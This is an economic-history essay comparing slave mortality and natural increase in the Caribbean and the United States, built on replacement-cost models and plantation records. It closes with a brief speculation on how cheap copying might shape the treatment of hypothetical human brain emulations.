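# Replacement cost and worker mortality: Caribbean and US slavery, and what they suggest about copied minds

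## How did enslaved populations in the Caribbean and the United States differ?

Between the early 1500s and the 1860s, slave ships carried about 12.5 million captives out of Africa. About 10.7 million survived the crossing, and nearly all of them landed in the Americas, according to SlaveVoyages, an online database of some 36,000 transatlantic voyages. Very few landed in what is now the United States. North America received under 4 percent of the captives, while the Caribbean and South America together received 95 percent (Eltis and Richardson 2022, *Major regions where captives disembarked*). Yet by the middle of the nineteenth century the United States had the largest enslaved population in the hemisphere, which had grown through births. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths exceeded births, and planters kept up their workforces by buying more people.

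Jamaica, the largest of Britain's sugar islands, took in some 750,000 to 800,000 Africans but had just over 300,000 black inhabitants when emancipation was complete in 1838. North America took in about 400,000 and had more than ten times that number of black inhabitants in 1865. Historians have long disagreed about the reasons for this difference.

### The dates

| Territory | End of the legal slave trade from Africa | End of slavery |
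|---|---|---|
| Danish West Indies | Start of 1803, under an edict of 1792 | 1848 |
| British Caribbean | 1807, with the last legal landings in early 1808 | 1834, with full freedom in 1838 |
| United States | 1 January 1808 | 1865 |

British emancipation has two dates because most formerly enslaved people became "apprentices" in August 1834 and still owed their old masters unpaid labour until August 1838. Some American owners lost access to African captives well before 1808. Virginia, for example, banned imports in 1778.

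The legal slave trade from Africa ended 45 years before slavery did in the Danish islands, about 27 years before in the British islands and 57 years before in the United States. During those years, owners still held people as property but could no longer legally buy new arrivals from Africa.

### Why the import figures differ

Records of the slave trade are incomplete. The SlaveVoyages editors' estimates imply about 41,000 departures from Africa, roughly 5,000 more than their database contains. Estimates of how many people were landed have changed as more records have come to light, and *A Tale of Two Plantations* (Dunn 2014) compares three of them. In 1969 the historian Philip Curtin estimated that 4,683,000 people were landed in the Caribbean and 399,000 in North America. In 2001 David Eltis, working from 27,000 voyages, estimated 4,371,100 and 361,100. By 2013 the database's editors had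 35,000 voyages and estimated 5,065,117 and 388,747. In all three estimates, about twelve or thirteen people were taken to the Caribbean for every one taken to North America.

The number of captives who stayed in Jamaica is harder to estimate than in most places because so many were landed there and then shipped on. Dunn's figures are 1,017,000 people landed between 1655 and 1807, of whom merchants re-exported about 210,000, mostly to Spanish colonies, leaving a little over 800,000. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, used the records of the island's duties on the trade and got 828,185 imported, 193,597 re-exported and 634,588 kept. His series starts 47 years later, has no data for 1788, and misses people smuggled in or out to avoid the duty. Borucki, Eltis and Wheat, in *Notes on the Estimates of the Intra-American Slave trade*, add ten percent to the taxed departures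 from Jamaica to allow for unreported ones, a correction that would lower any estimate of how many stayed.

For North America, by contrast, a count of direct landings from Africa is too low. The historian Greg O'Malley told UC Santa Cruz that he kept finding books that reported, for example, 90,000 people of African descent in North Carolina on the eve of the Revolution but only one slave ship from Africa. The rest of the colony's arrivals had come by other routes, some of them on merchant vessels from Jamaica. O'Malley estimates that traders shipped onward more than 400,000 of the Africans who reached British American ports. Most went to French and Spanish colonies, but some went to the mainland.

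These corrections are far too small to account for the difference. By Dunn's figures, Jamaica had about 385,000 people of African origin in 1807, enslaved and free, after keeping more than 800,000 arrivals. Virginia had about 410,000 after importing 101,000 from Africa. Jamaica therefore had roughly one living person for every two arrivals, while Virginia had roughly four for each arrival.

### What natural increase measures

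Natural increase is a surplus of births over deaths, and natural decrease is the reverse. Neither counts people who arrive or leave, so a population in natural decrease can still grow through purchases. Jamaica's enslaved population rose from about 45,000 in 1703 to about 300,000 in 1800, while Sheridan's figure for net arrivals over the century is about 575,000. The opening population and the arrivals total 620,000, which is 320,000 more than the population in 1800. Some of the missing people had gained their freedom or escaped, but most of the gap is natural decrease.

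Natural decrease doesn't directly measure how many people owners worked to death, because it depends on births as well as deaths. Births depend on how many women of childbearing age there are and how often they have children. Suppose 30 people die each year in an invented population of 1,000. If 250 of the population are women of childbearing age, and each has a child every six years on average, there will be about 42 births a year and the population will grow by 12. If there are only 150 such women and everything else is the same, there will be 25 births and the population will shrink by 5, even though there are no more deaths than before.

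Slave ships delivered people in similarly lopsided proportions. In the 121 cargoes to Jamaica that Sheridan tabulates from the 1760s to the 1780s, about 62 percent of the captives were male. He also cites Herbert Klein's count of nearly 50,000 people landed there in the 1790s, only 7 percent of them children. An estate that bought such a group got few mothers and few girls who would later become mothers. As the adults aged, deaths among them rose, and there was no large younger generation to replace them.

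New arrivals also had to survive "seasoning", the first one to three years in the colony, when mortality was especially high. Heavy buying could therefore produce natural decrease regardless of how owners treated the people they bought. Sheridan's rough estimates of Jamaica's natural decrease fall from 3.6 percent a year in the first quarter of the eighteenth century to 2.0 percent in the last. He attributes the fall partly to better food, housing and medical care, and partly to rising shares of women and Creoles (people born in the colony).

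### Mesopotamia and Mount Airy

Dunn spent some forty years reconstructing the lives of about 2,000 people on two estates, one in the Caribbean and one in the United States. He chose them largely because their owners had kept unusually full lists of the people they held.

Mesopotamia was a sugar estate in western Jamaica. For most of the period from 1762 to 1833, its owners were Joseph Foster Barham and his son of the same name, who lived in England and ran it through agents. The estate's bookkeepers recorded 420 births and 751 deaths in those years. Deaths exceeded births by 331, which is more than the 268 people who lived on the estate at the start. The Barhams responded by buying 415 people, 137 of them straight from African ships and 278 from other estates in Jamaica.

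The population was 268 in 1762. By 1833 there had been 420 births, 415 purchases and 751 deaths, and another 23 people had escaped for good, been sold off the island or gained their freedom. That leaves 329 people, which matches the 1833 inventory. Dunn thinks the true number of births was a good deal higher, because the bookkeepers seem to have left out many babies who died within hours or days. Including those babies would raise births and deaths equally, so deaths would still exceed births by 331. The younger Barham stopped buying people after 1820, and the population then fell every year.

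Low fertility was a large part of the problem. In an essay for Commonplace, *From Minnesota to Barbados, Jamaica, Virginia, and Alabama* (2001), Dunn reported that nearly half the women at Mesopotamia had no children, though one, Minny, had fourteen. Almost all the young women did extremely hard field labour, which he links to the estate's many miscarriages and stillbirths. Despite the high death rate, the estate always had a surprising number of older people who were too worn out to do much. One woman, Love, worked in the field gang for about forty years, lived for about thirty more without working, and died at about eighty-three.

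Mount Airy grew tobacco and grain in tidewater Virginia. Its owners, John Tayloe III and then his son William Henry Tayloe, lived there and managed it themselves. Between 1809 and 1863 they recorded 293 more births than deaths among the people they enslaved, with nearly two births for every death. Enslaved women there did less strenuous work, ate better and were exposed to less disease than those at Mesopotamia. A field hand named Sally had thirteen children and at least forty-two grandchildren.

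The Tayloes had more workers than they could use and made money from the surplus. According to Dunn's companion website, also called *A Tale of Two Plantations*, they moved 329 people to distant work sites and sold 99. Many of those they moved went eight hundred miles to new cotton plantations in Alabama. The Tayloes were especially likely to move teenage boys and sell teenage girls. So having a reason to welcome births did not make an owner kind. Speaking at Harvard about the book, Dunn called this treatment of families "just about as bad as working them to death", in the words of the Harvard Gazette's *Slavery's lost lives, found*.

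Comparing these two estates cannot show which difference between them mattered, though, because they differed in crop, climate, diet and disease, and in whether the owner ever saw the people he owned. The records also cover different periods. Most of the Mesopotamia record comes from years when African captives were still for sale, while the Mount Airy record begins the year after the federal ban.

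### The popular explanation

The usual account explains the difference by price. A Jamaican planter could buy an adult for less than it cost to bring up a child, so he drove his workers hard, let them die and bought others. American owners lost that option in 1808, and from then on they had to keep people alive and encourage births. This account is based on replacement cost, which is what an owner must spend or give up to replace a worker who dies or is used up. On this account, owners use people up when replacement cost is low and take care of them, as they would an expensive machine, when it is high.

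This hypothesis is reasonable, and Sheridan accepts a good part of it. He writes that raising a Creole child generally cost a Jamaican planter more than buying an African, and he names this as one contributor to the island's losses, along with overwork, underfeeding, accidents, disease and brutal punishment.

But there are reasons to be cautious about it. Virginia's enslaved population was growing by births long before 1808, so the federal ban cannot have started that growth. The direction of causation is also unclear. Dunn explains the huge difference in imports by the difference in births and deaths, with the Caribbean taking so many more people because the ones already there kept dying. In the popular account, people died because planters could get so many more. These could both be true, since each new shipload brought more men and more deaths from seasoning, which created more vacancies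 to fill. Also, two-thirds of the people the Barhams bought came from other Jamaican estates, so their prices may have differed from those of captives fresh off a ship.

We can test whether replacement cost was the main cause. If it was, deaths should have fallen, or births risen, once the slave trade was cut off. Plantations with the same access to replacements should also have had similar death and birth rates, whatever they grew.

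### Emulations and copies

The same question arises for emulations, hypothetical workers that would be computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as those people would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's output, as a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, while an emulation has to reproduce the internal processes that caused the output. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

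Nobody is close to doing this for a person. In September 2026, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced a wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). It covers all 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Within days, people were posting videos of "fly brains" playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and stated plainly that no one has uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection or the cells' electrical properties. Most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

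A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as a fly's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost over $8 trillion, and the map alone would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no one has recorded every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain. Stanford has announced a more modest effort to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data, and that doubts remain about whether the project is feasible or useful.

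If someone did make a working emulation of a skilled person, its owner could save its state at one moment and start as many copies from that state as the hardware would run. Replacing a copy that had broken down would take a little computing rather than a slave voyage or a childhood, so it would cost far less than replacing a worker ever cost a Jamaican planter. That is alarming if cheap replacement made Jamaica so deadly. But if the main causes were sugar, disease and a shortage of women, Jamaica's history is a much weaker guide to how emulations would be treated, because they would not cut cane, catch fevers or bear children.

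## When does it pay an owner to work people to death?

An owner who drives the people he holds harder gets more sugar or cotton this year, but he also kills more of them, and each death costs him money. If he cares only about money, he decides how hard to drive them by weighing that cost against the value of the extra crop.

Economists made this calculation while slavery was still legal. In *Say on Colonial Slave Labor*, an extract from his treatise on political economy, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say uses figures to dispute the view of Adam Smith and others that slave labour was expensive, partly because overwork shortened workers' lives and masters had to pay heavily to replace them. By his account, a West Indian planter paid about $400 to buy a worker and spent about $60 a year on his upkeep. Say added 10 percent of the purchase price each year to allow for the loss of the investment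 when the worker died. The total was $100 a year, while a free labourer there would have cost about $375. On these figures, replacing people was a real expense, but small compared with the value of their labour.

But Say took the death rate as given. To find out how hard it pays an owner to drive people, we have to let the death rate depend on how hard they are worked.

### The owner's calculation

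Let e be work intensity, meaning how long and how hard an owner makes a worker work. The other quantities are:

- y(e), the value of what the worker produces in a year, after the cost of overseers
- c, the worker's upkeep for the year
- m(e), the chance that the worker dies during the year
- P, the replacement cost

On average, the owner's yearly profit from each worker is

y(e) − c − m(e)P

The last term is the yearly cost of deaths. If 5 percent of workers die each year and each costs 60 to replace, deaths cost the owner 3 a year for every worker he holds.

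Now suppose he raises intensity slightly. Output rises at the rate y'(e) and the death risk rises at the rate m'(e), so the cost of deaths rises at the rate m'(e)P. He gains as long as the extra output is worth more than the extra deaths cost him, and he stops where

y'(e) = m'(e)P

In words, the owner stops where the extra output equals the extra deaths times the price of a death. This assumes that each further bit of effort adds less output than the last and at least as much risk. Under that assumption, a higher P always means a lower intensity. (Differentiating the condition gives de/dP = m'(e) / (y''(e) − m''(e)P), which has a positive top and a negative bottom.)

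The cost of upkeep affects how hard an owner works people only if it changes with the intensity of the work. In practice it does, because people need more food when they work harder. Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, compares an owner who starved his workers to a truck owner who deprived his truck of gasoline. Paying for the extra food uses up some of the gain from harder work, so the owner works people a little less hard than he would if upkeep were fixed.

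If P is zero, the condition becomes y'(e) = 0, so the owner has a financial reason to limit intensity only when pushing harder would reduce output. He would still let people sleep, because, as Barzel points out, fatigue eventually makes an extra hour of work worthless. But he would have no financial reason to avoid a pace that killed people, provided they produced as much as possible until they died and someone else took their place at once. Barzel's owner spreads a worker's effort over a whole career, which is profitable only if he would lose something by wearing the worker out sooner.

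An owner will pay for a doctor or better food if it prevents losses greater than its cost, so he will spend at most a worker's market value to save that worker's life. Barzel uses this to explain why enslaved women in the American South died in childbirth less often than white women, while enslaved infants died more often than white infants. A woman of childbearing age was worth about $400 to $500 to her owner, and an infant about a tenth of that. An owner with no feeling for either would spend up to $500 to save the mother but only about $50 to save her baby.

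Some economic models of slavery leave out deaths. In *The Optimal Utilization of Slaves*, Canarella and Tomaske (1975) modelled an owner who gets labour out of people through a mixture of force and small rewards. They assumed that overwork did not reduce the number of workers, because they saw no evidence that owners on Southern plantations systematically starved people or worked them to death. But they added that a model should allow for these practices where slave prices were low because captors took people during war or political oppression. That description fits much of the Atlantic slave trade.

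They may also have judged Southern owners too leniently. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, cite plantation journals that record many deaths of overworked and underfed people. Barzel explains how a profit-seeking owner could cause such deaths even when workers were expensive. If an owner matched each person's daily task to their strength, everyone would have a reason to seem weak. Many owners therefore set the same quota for everybody, and weaker people could die of exhaustion trying to meet it. In the formula, the owner can adjust each worker's risk of death precisely, which he couldn't do with a single quota.

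### A worked example

The figures here are invented. An owner can choose between two regimes. Under the milder one, each worker produces 20 a year and 3 percent of workers die each year. Under the harsher one, each produces 24 and 8 percent die. Upkeep is 10 per worker per year under both. For every hundred workers, the harsher regime brings in an extra 400 and kills five more people each year.

| Replacement cost (P) | Yearly profit per worker, milder regime | Yearly profit per worker, harsher regime |
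|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| 80 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The two regimes are equally profitable when a replacement costs 80 (P = 80), because the deadlier one brings in an extra 400 and causes five extra deaths, which is 80 per death. If a replacement costs 40, the owner makes 2 more per worker each year under the deadlier regime, but if a replacement costs 100, he makes 1 less.

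The auction price understates P when many new arrivals die in seasoning. *The Labor Productivity Differential Between the West Indies and West Africa* (Khan 2022) collects estimates of these deaths. The lowest is 15 percent of arrivals within a year, and the highest, for the West Indies in the first half of the eighteenth century, is 40 to 50 percent within three years. If half of all arrivals die, an owner must buy two people at 40 each to get one seasoned worker. His replacement cost is then about 80, less the value of whatever work the other person did before dying, and the harsher regime no longer has much of an advantage. Heavy losses among new arrivals therefore gave owners a reason to look after the survivors.

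### How an import ban changes the price of a death

In the formula, a ban on imports can affect work intensity only by changing P, which in a working market is the market value of a living worker. Even an owner who never buys anyone loses that amount when a worker dies, because he could have sold the worker.

Suppose an owner cannot buy a replacement at any price. A death then costs him everything he would have earned from that worker in future. If the interest rate is r, and the worker's yearly output and risk of death stay the same, those future earnings are worth

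V = (y − c) / (r + m)

Dividing by r alone would give the value of a permanent income. Adding m accounts for the yearly chance that the worker dies and the income stops. The intensity that maximizes V satisfies y'(e) = m'(e)V, the same rule as before with V in place of P. In the invented example, at 6 percent interest, a worker is worth about 111 under the milder regime and 100 under the harsher one, so an owner who can't replace people chooses the milder regime.

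Imports hold P down, because nobody will pay much more for a worker already in the colony than it costs to buy and season a new arrival. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, makes a similar point about where slavery could survive. While imports continued, a worker in the American North had to earn only enough to cover the import price. Once imports stopped, he had to earn as much in the North as he would in the South, or his owner would profit by selling him south. An import ban therefore matters most to owners in poorer areas who can sell people to richer areas.

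But P can also be high while imports continue. Khan reports that slave prices more than doubled during the eighteenth century as traders brought captives from further inland. Prices rose especially steeply in Jamaica and Trinidad from 1783, when planters expected the legal trade to end and speculated on a shortage. If owners respond to P, some should have begun to treat people more carefully years before any ban took effect. But a ban would have little effect if births already supplied as many workers as owners wanted.

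The price of the crop matters too. If the price of cotton doubles while P stays the same, the extra cotton from harder driving is worth twice as much but a death costs the owner the same, so intensity rises. Hornbeck and Logan quote an American enslaver who compared the two prices in 1849. He recalled a time when a farmer could wear out one worker and buy another, but he thought slave prices were now too high relative to the price of cotton, so owners had better make people "last as long as possible". His remark is good evidence that some owners reasoned this way, though it doesn't show how many did.

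### Buying against rearing

An owner can also replace workers by raising children. This pays if raising them costs less than buying people of the same age, but the owner has to spend the money years before he gets any return.

Suppose a child's upkeep costs £5 a year for 14 years. That is £70 in total, but an owner who had lent out the money instead would have earned interest on it. With payments at the end of each year, the cost by the time the child is 14 is

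£5 × ((1 + r)¹⁴ − 1) / r

This comes to about £105 at 6 percent interest and £140 at 10 percent. If a healthy fourteen-year-old cost £120, the owner would do better to rear a child at the lower rate and to buy one at the higher rate.

Children who die raise the cost of rearing each survivor. If one child dies after two years of upkeep for every child who reaches 14, the money spent on the child who died will have grown to about £21 at 6 percent interest, or £33 at 10 percent, by the time the survivor is 14. The rearing cost per survivor is then about £126 or £173. Interest builds up longest on the work the mother misses around the birth, because that loss comes first. Each pound's worth of missed work adds £2.26 to the final cost at 6 percent and £3.80 at 10 percent.

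The £5 is probably too high. Khan cites an average upkeep of £4 to £5 a year for each enslaved person in the British West Indies between 1763 and 1788, and a small child would have eaten less than an adult. Children also started work well before 14, and their work would have paid for some of their keep. Say noted that they had little exemption from labour, and American plantation owners classed them as "quarter-hands" before promoting them to "half-hands".

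Buying a captive could be cheaper than raising a child because the captive's family had already paid to bring him up, and his captors paid only to seize and move him. The historian Philip Curtin concluded that within Africa, raising a child to 14 cost significantly more than buying a fully grown captive. Khan objects that Curtin used the prices of food sold to slave ships, which included the cost of hauling it to the coast and loading it. Local families would have paid less, so Curtin's figures exaggerate the cost of rearing, perhaps by enough to undermine his conclusion.

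The price of an infant is a guide to whether owners expected rearing to pay. A buyer takes on the later costs of bringing up the child, so he will pay something only if he expects the child's future work to be worth more than those costs. Barzel's figure of about $50 for an infant suggests that American owners expected to profit from births, even after allowing for the many children who died.

### Interest, debt and short tenure

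High interest rates discourage an owner from rearing children and encourage him to work adults harder. In the invented example, raising the interest rate from 6 to 12 percent makes the harsher regime more profitable, although each regime's output, upkeep and death rate stay the same. At 12 percent, a worker who can't be replaced is worth about 67 under the milder regime and 70 under the harsher one. At 9.5 percent, the worker is worth 80 under both. Above that rate, the extra output in the early years is worth more to the owner than the later years of work he loses.

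The economist Robin Hanson thinks interest rates explain much of the history of slavery. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that slave populations usually dwindled until war replenished them, probably because for most of history interest rates were too high for raising slave children to be profitable. Crops and farm animals mature much faster, so owners could afford to breed those. He considers the American South unusual in several ways, including its low interest rates.

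This is plausible, but Hanson's post is a quick review of the literature and gives no figures for interest rates or rearing costs. Whether rearing children pays also depends on the price of captives. If a fourteen-year-old cost £200 to buy, then rearing one at £5 a year would pay at any interest rate up to about 15 percent, ignoring deaths and the mother's lost work. Owners might therefore still rear children where interest rates were high, if captives were very expensive.

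The relevant rate is what the owner could earn by using his money another way, which may be much more than a bank would charge him. Jean-Baptiste Say claimed that an estate in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, could repay its purchase price in six years, a return of roughly 17 percent a year. A planter who could earn that much by expanding would have to value the cost of rearing a child at about £230, more than three times the £70 he actually spent.

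Debt makes this worse. A planter who has borrowed at 10 percent needs his workers to earn at least that much, and if he can't make this year's payment he may lose the estate long before a newborn is old enough to work in the fields. He may choose the harsher regime because he needs the money now, even if it lowers the value of everything he owns.

Owners who planned to leave also had less reason to wait. Say wrote that most founders of the sugar colonies wanted to make a fortune quickly and go home to enjoy it. This need not lead to overwork if an owner can sell his workers when he leaves and buyers can see who is worn out, because they will pay less for those people. But where damage was hard to detect, an owner could work people too hard for a few years and pass part of the loss on to whoever bought them. American buyers evidently suspected hidden faults. Hanson notes that they paid more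 for people whom the seller guaranteed to be healthy, and less for those an owner had chosen to sell than for those he had been forced to sell.

Managers had a similar incentive. Hanson argues that distant ownership encouraged overwork because local managers' rewards depended more on immediate production. If an overseer's pay rises with this year's crop and he loses nothing when a worker dies, he behaves as though P were zero. The Barhams, who ran Mesopotamia from England through agents, may have had good reason to keep people alive but been unable to make their agents do so.

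### The loss the owner leaves out

P measures only what a death costs the owner. The person who dies loses far more, as do their family and friends, but the owner does not count these losses. Hornbeck and Logan estimate the size of the difference in their paper on the economic gains from emancipation in the United States.

Hornbeck and Logan estimate that in 1860 an enslaved person produced about $60 a year on average, counting adults and children together. About $30 went on that person's consumption, and the owner kept the other $30. If owners expected a 7 percent return, $30 a year was worth about $430, which is their estimate of an enslaved person's average market value.

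They measure the worker's side with the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from how much extra pay people want for taking small risks of death. If someone will accept an extra 1 percent chance of dying in a year for an extra 1.5 years' pay, the implied value is 150 years' pay. Free people on Southern farms earned about $40 a year each, again averaged over adults and children, so the implied value is about $6,000.

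This is about fourteen times the market value. An owner who followed the formula would therefore count a death as about a fourteenth of the loss to the person who died. In the invented example with P = 40, the worker's own loss would be about 560. The harsher regime gains the owner 4 a year in output for each worker and imposes an expected loss of 28 on that worker. When P rises to 100, the owner switches to the milder regime, but he would still refuse any further improvement that cost him slightly more than it saved him, however many lives it would save.

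The formula also leaves out pain, exhaustion and fear, which people suffer even if they survive. Hornbeck and Logan try to include the whole burden of enslavement by converting the $6,000 into a yearly cost of $420, again at 7 percent. They compare this with the owner's yearly cost of $60 for the worker's consumption and the $30 return on the worker's price. They also give two lower estimates. After emancipation, landowners offered about two and a half times the usual pay for gang labour, and most people still turned it down, which suggests that the work alone cost them more than $100 a year. Adding an amount for the loss of control over the rest of their time raises the figure to $180.

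The $420 is a rough figure because it depends on modern studies of small risks, and Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that nobody knows how well these apply to a lifetime of slavery. If people valued their lives at 100 years' income instead of 150, the value of a life would be $4,000, or about nine times the market value. But even the lowest estimate of the yearly cost is well above $60. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, also find a very large loss using a different method. They model how emancipation changed where people lived and what work they did, and estimate that it raised the welfare of formerly enslaved people by roughly 1,200 percent.

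Very few enslaved people could buy their freedom, even though it was worth much more to them than to their owners. Engerman (1973), in *Some Considerations Relating to Property Rights in Man*, points out that an enslaved person had almost nothing to offer a lender except his future labour, so borrowing the price of his freedom would in effect have meant pledging himself to a new master. Engerman cites an estimate that coartación, a Spanish arrangement for self-purchase, could have freed only 0.6 percent of enslaved people a year at its peak in the 1850s. In the United States in 1860, owners freed people by any means at about an eighth of that rate. Barzel adds that some owners refused to sell people their freedom because anyone who hoped to buy it had a reason to work badly and bring the price down.

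## Did Caribbean planters choose to buy rather than rear?

For most of the eighteenth century, planters in the British Caribbean could buy as many Africans as they had the money or credit for. It is much easier to find out what they paid for these people than what they would have spent on raising a child. Historians disagree about whether planters decided against rearing children or just neglected mothers and babies in their hurry to make sugar.

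### Prices and rearing costs

In *Slave prices, the African slave trade, and productivity in the Caribbean, 1674–1807*, Eltis, Lewis and Richardson (2005) compared sugar prices with the prices of nearly 230,000 people sold on arrival from Africa. They concluded that average output per enslaved worker rose throughout the Caribbean. Between 1700 and 1790, planters' demand for enslaved workers also grew, by 90 percent in Barbados and by 600 percent in Jamaica and Cuba.

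Average slave prices across the Americas, as given in McCusker's *Price of slaves in the Western Hemisphere*, more than tripled between the 1680s and the last years of the British trade. The last two columns below apply the previous section's rearing calculation to these prices. They show the most an owner could spend on a child each year for 14 years, net of the value of the child's work, before buying became cheaper.

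| Period | Average price | Yearly limit at 6 percent interest | Yearly limit at 10 percent interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1688 | £20.85 | £0.99 | £0.75 |
| 1714–1738 | £28.27 | £1.35 | £1.01 |
| 1754–1763 | £33.61 | £1.60 | £1.20 |
| 1764–1774 | £44.40 | £2.11 | £1.59 |
| 1784–1792 | £60.58 | £2.88 | £2.17 |
| 1793–1807 | £72.33 | £3.44 | £2.59 |

Khan's estimate that upkeep for the average enslaved person cost £4 to £5 a year dates from 1763–88. If upkeep was similar earlier in the century, rearing a child at 1714–1738 prices would have been cheaper than buying only if the child's upkeep cost about a third of the average or less. By 1784–1792, a child's upkeep could cost more than half the average and rearing would still be cheaper than buying, at 6 percent interest.

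These limits leave out deaths, which raised the cost of both methods. Some of the people a planter bought died before they had done much work, and many of the children born on his estate died young. John Castles, who practised medicine in Grenada for more than twenty years, told a House of Commons committee that fewer than one child in three reached puberty. If he was right, an owner lost a mother's work around at least three births for every child who grew up. *Doctors and Slaves* (Sheridan 1985) compares his testimony with Grenada's registers from 1820, which record far fewer infant deaths but may omit some babies who died in their first nine days.

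People at the time generally thought that buying was cheaper. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, told the Commons in 1789 that planters made more by importing Africans than by rearing infants. He had reason to stress this, but planters seem to have agreed with him. According to Morgan's *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834* (2006), they compared the two costs and regarded buying as necessary. Sheridan thinks the low cost of captives was probably the main reason that deaths exceeded births. But Wilberforce's statement gives no cost in pounds for rearing a child, so we can't use it to work out how large the difference was or when it closed.

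It had clearly narrowed by the end of the century. David Collins, a doctor with long experience in St Vincent, wrote in his 1803 manual for planters that every owner must now be anxious to increase births, partly out of a better sense of duty and partly because Africans had become so expensive. The change may have come later in Jamaica than elsewhere. Sheridan gives average prices there of £45 in 1792–95 and £58 in 1796–99, well below McCusker's average for the Americas.

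A planter could also buy a child whom an African family had already raised through the years when children were most likely to die. Galenson found in *The Atlantic Slave Trade and the Barbados Market, 1673–1723* (1982) that rising slave prices in the West Indies increased the share of children among the captives shipped. We would expect this if a child took up nearly as much of a ship's space and food as an adult but sold for less, because shipping children would then be profitable only when prices were high. William Beckford, a Jamaican planter, thought it best to buy people aged 12 to 16.

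### Losses in Jamaica

Sheridan estimates that Jamaica's rate of natural decrease fell mostly after 1750. The rate was still 3.5 percent a year in the second quarter of the eighteenth century, then dropped to 2.7 percent in the third and 2.0 percent in the fourth. On these figures, the rate fell while slave prices rose, as we would expect if owners took more care of people who cost more to replace.

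*Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean* (Burnard 2023) gives rates that move in the opposite direction. By his account, Jamaica's natural decrease rose from 2.5 percent a year in 1726–50 to 3.4 percent in 1751–75, and that of Barbados rose from 2.8 to 4.8 percent. In the Windward Islands, where planters were setting up new sugar estates after 1763, it was 11.3 percent. Burnard argues that planters responded to rising slave prices and a long fall in the price of sugar by making enslaved people work harder. Sugar output per worker doubled between 1750 and 1810.

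We can roughly check the disputed period with Sheridan's totals. Jamaica had about 115,000 enslaved people in 1750, kept about 167,000 new arrivals over the next 25 years, and had about 200,000 enslaved people in 1775. The 1775 population was therefore about 82,000 smaller than the 1750 population plus arrivals, a loss of about 2 percent of the average population each year. This weakly supports Sheridan, because the population figures are estimates, and an error of 20,000 in either would change the rate by half a percentage point. These figures are too uncertain to show whether higher prices made owners more careful.

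The evidence is clearer that new arrivals died at very high rates, though estimates vary a lot. Charles Leslie wrote in 1740 that almost half of those who came to Jamaica died in seasoning. The planter and historian Edward Long, writing some decades later, admitted that a quarter died within 18 months. On the Codrington estates in Barbados, 43 percent of the people bought between 1741 and 1746 died within three years. The historian J. R. Ward puts the average much lower, at about 15 or 20 percent in three years.

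Collins thought that nearly a quarter of new arrivals died within three or four years. He attributed the deaths to diseases from the voyage, the change of climate, hard labour, harsh treatment, suicide, and food that was scarce, bad or unfamiliar. He considered labour the most frequent cause. James Grainger, a doctor in St Kitts, had written in 1764 that making a newcomer hoe alongside a seasoned gang was murder, and that nobody could be seasoned in less than a year.

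Buying in bulk could therefore raise an estate's death rate within months. At Worthy Park, a large Jamaican sugar estate, 43 people were born and 74 died between 1783 and 1791. The owner bought 144 people in 1792 and many more in 1793. From 1792 to 1796, 48 people were born and 137 died, so deaths rose from eight or nine a year to around thirty. Almost a quarter of the newcomers died within three years.

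### Twenty-five people at Egypt estate

Thomas Thistlewood's daily diary shows how he treated newly arrived Africans as overseer of Egypt, a sugar estate in western Jamaica. The estate was fairly unproductive, and 89 enslaved people lived there in 1751. Radburn's *[M]anaged at first as if they were beasts* uses the diary to follow 25 Africans through their first years at Egypt. John Cope, who managed and then owned the estate, bought these 15 men, 8 women and 2 boys between May 1754 and June 1755.

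Thistlewood knew the usual advice about seasoning. In 1754 he had copied out the instructions of Richard Beckford, who owned nearly a thousand people in Jamaica and wanted newcomers treated gently and introduced to work gradually. But he sent 24 of the 25 to work within six days of their arrival, some the next day, and the other man after 19 days. Within about two months they were carrying heavy baskets of manure to the cane fields.

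They were also hungry. Those whom Thistlewood fed usually got a herring and a pint of flour a day, a ration he kept low so that they would hurry to plant their own food. Sixteen of the 25 ran away at least once. Thistlewood had 19 of the 25 flogged, and he raped all eight women.

Radburn's explanation is that Cope was deep in debt and had borrowed more to buy these people. Sugar prices were rising, and he wanted to sell as much as he could while prices were high. If the newcomers had spent a year or two on light work, he would have had their full labour only later, when prices might have fallen and his creditors would want their money. Radburn thinks many Jamaican planters were in the same position. He adds that newcomers went almost straight to the fields even at Golden Grove, a huge estate whose absentee owner kept demanding more sugar.

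A long rest for newcomers may have been a poor investment even for an owner with plenty of cash and no debts. Suppose that easing people into work saved the life of one newcomer in ten. At the average price for 1754–63, the owner would save about £3.40 in replacement costs for each person he bought. Edward Long reckoned that a sugar estate with 300 enslaved people could make about £5,000 a year, or nearly £17 a person. At that rate, one person's work brought in £3.40 in about ten weeks. The calculation is crude, since Long's profit also included the return on land and machinery, but it suggests that an owner who cared only about money would not have allowed anywhere near the year that Grainger recommended.

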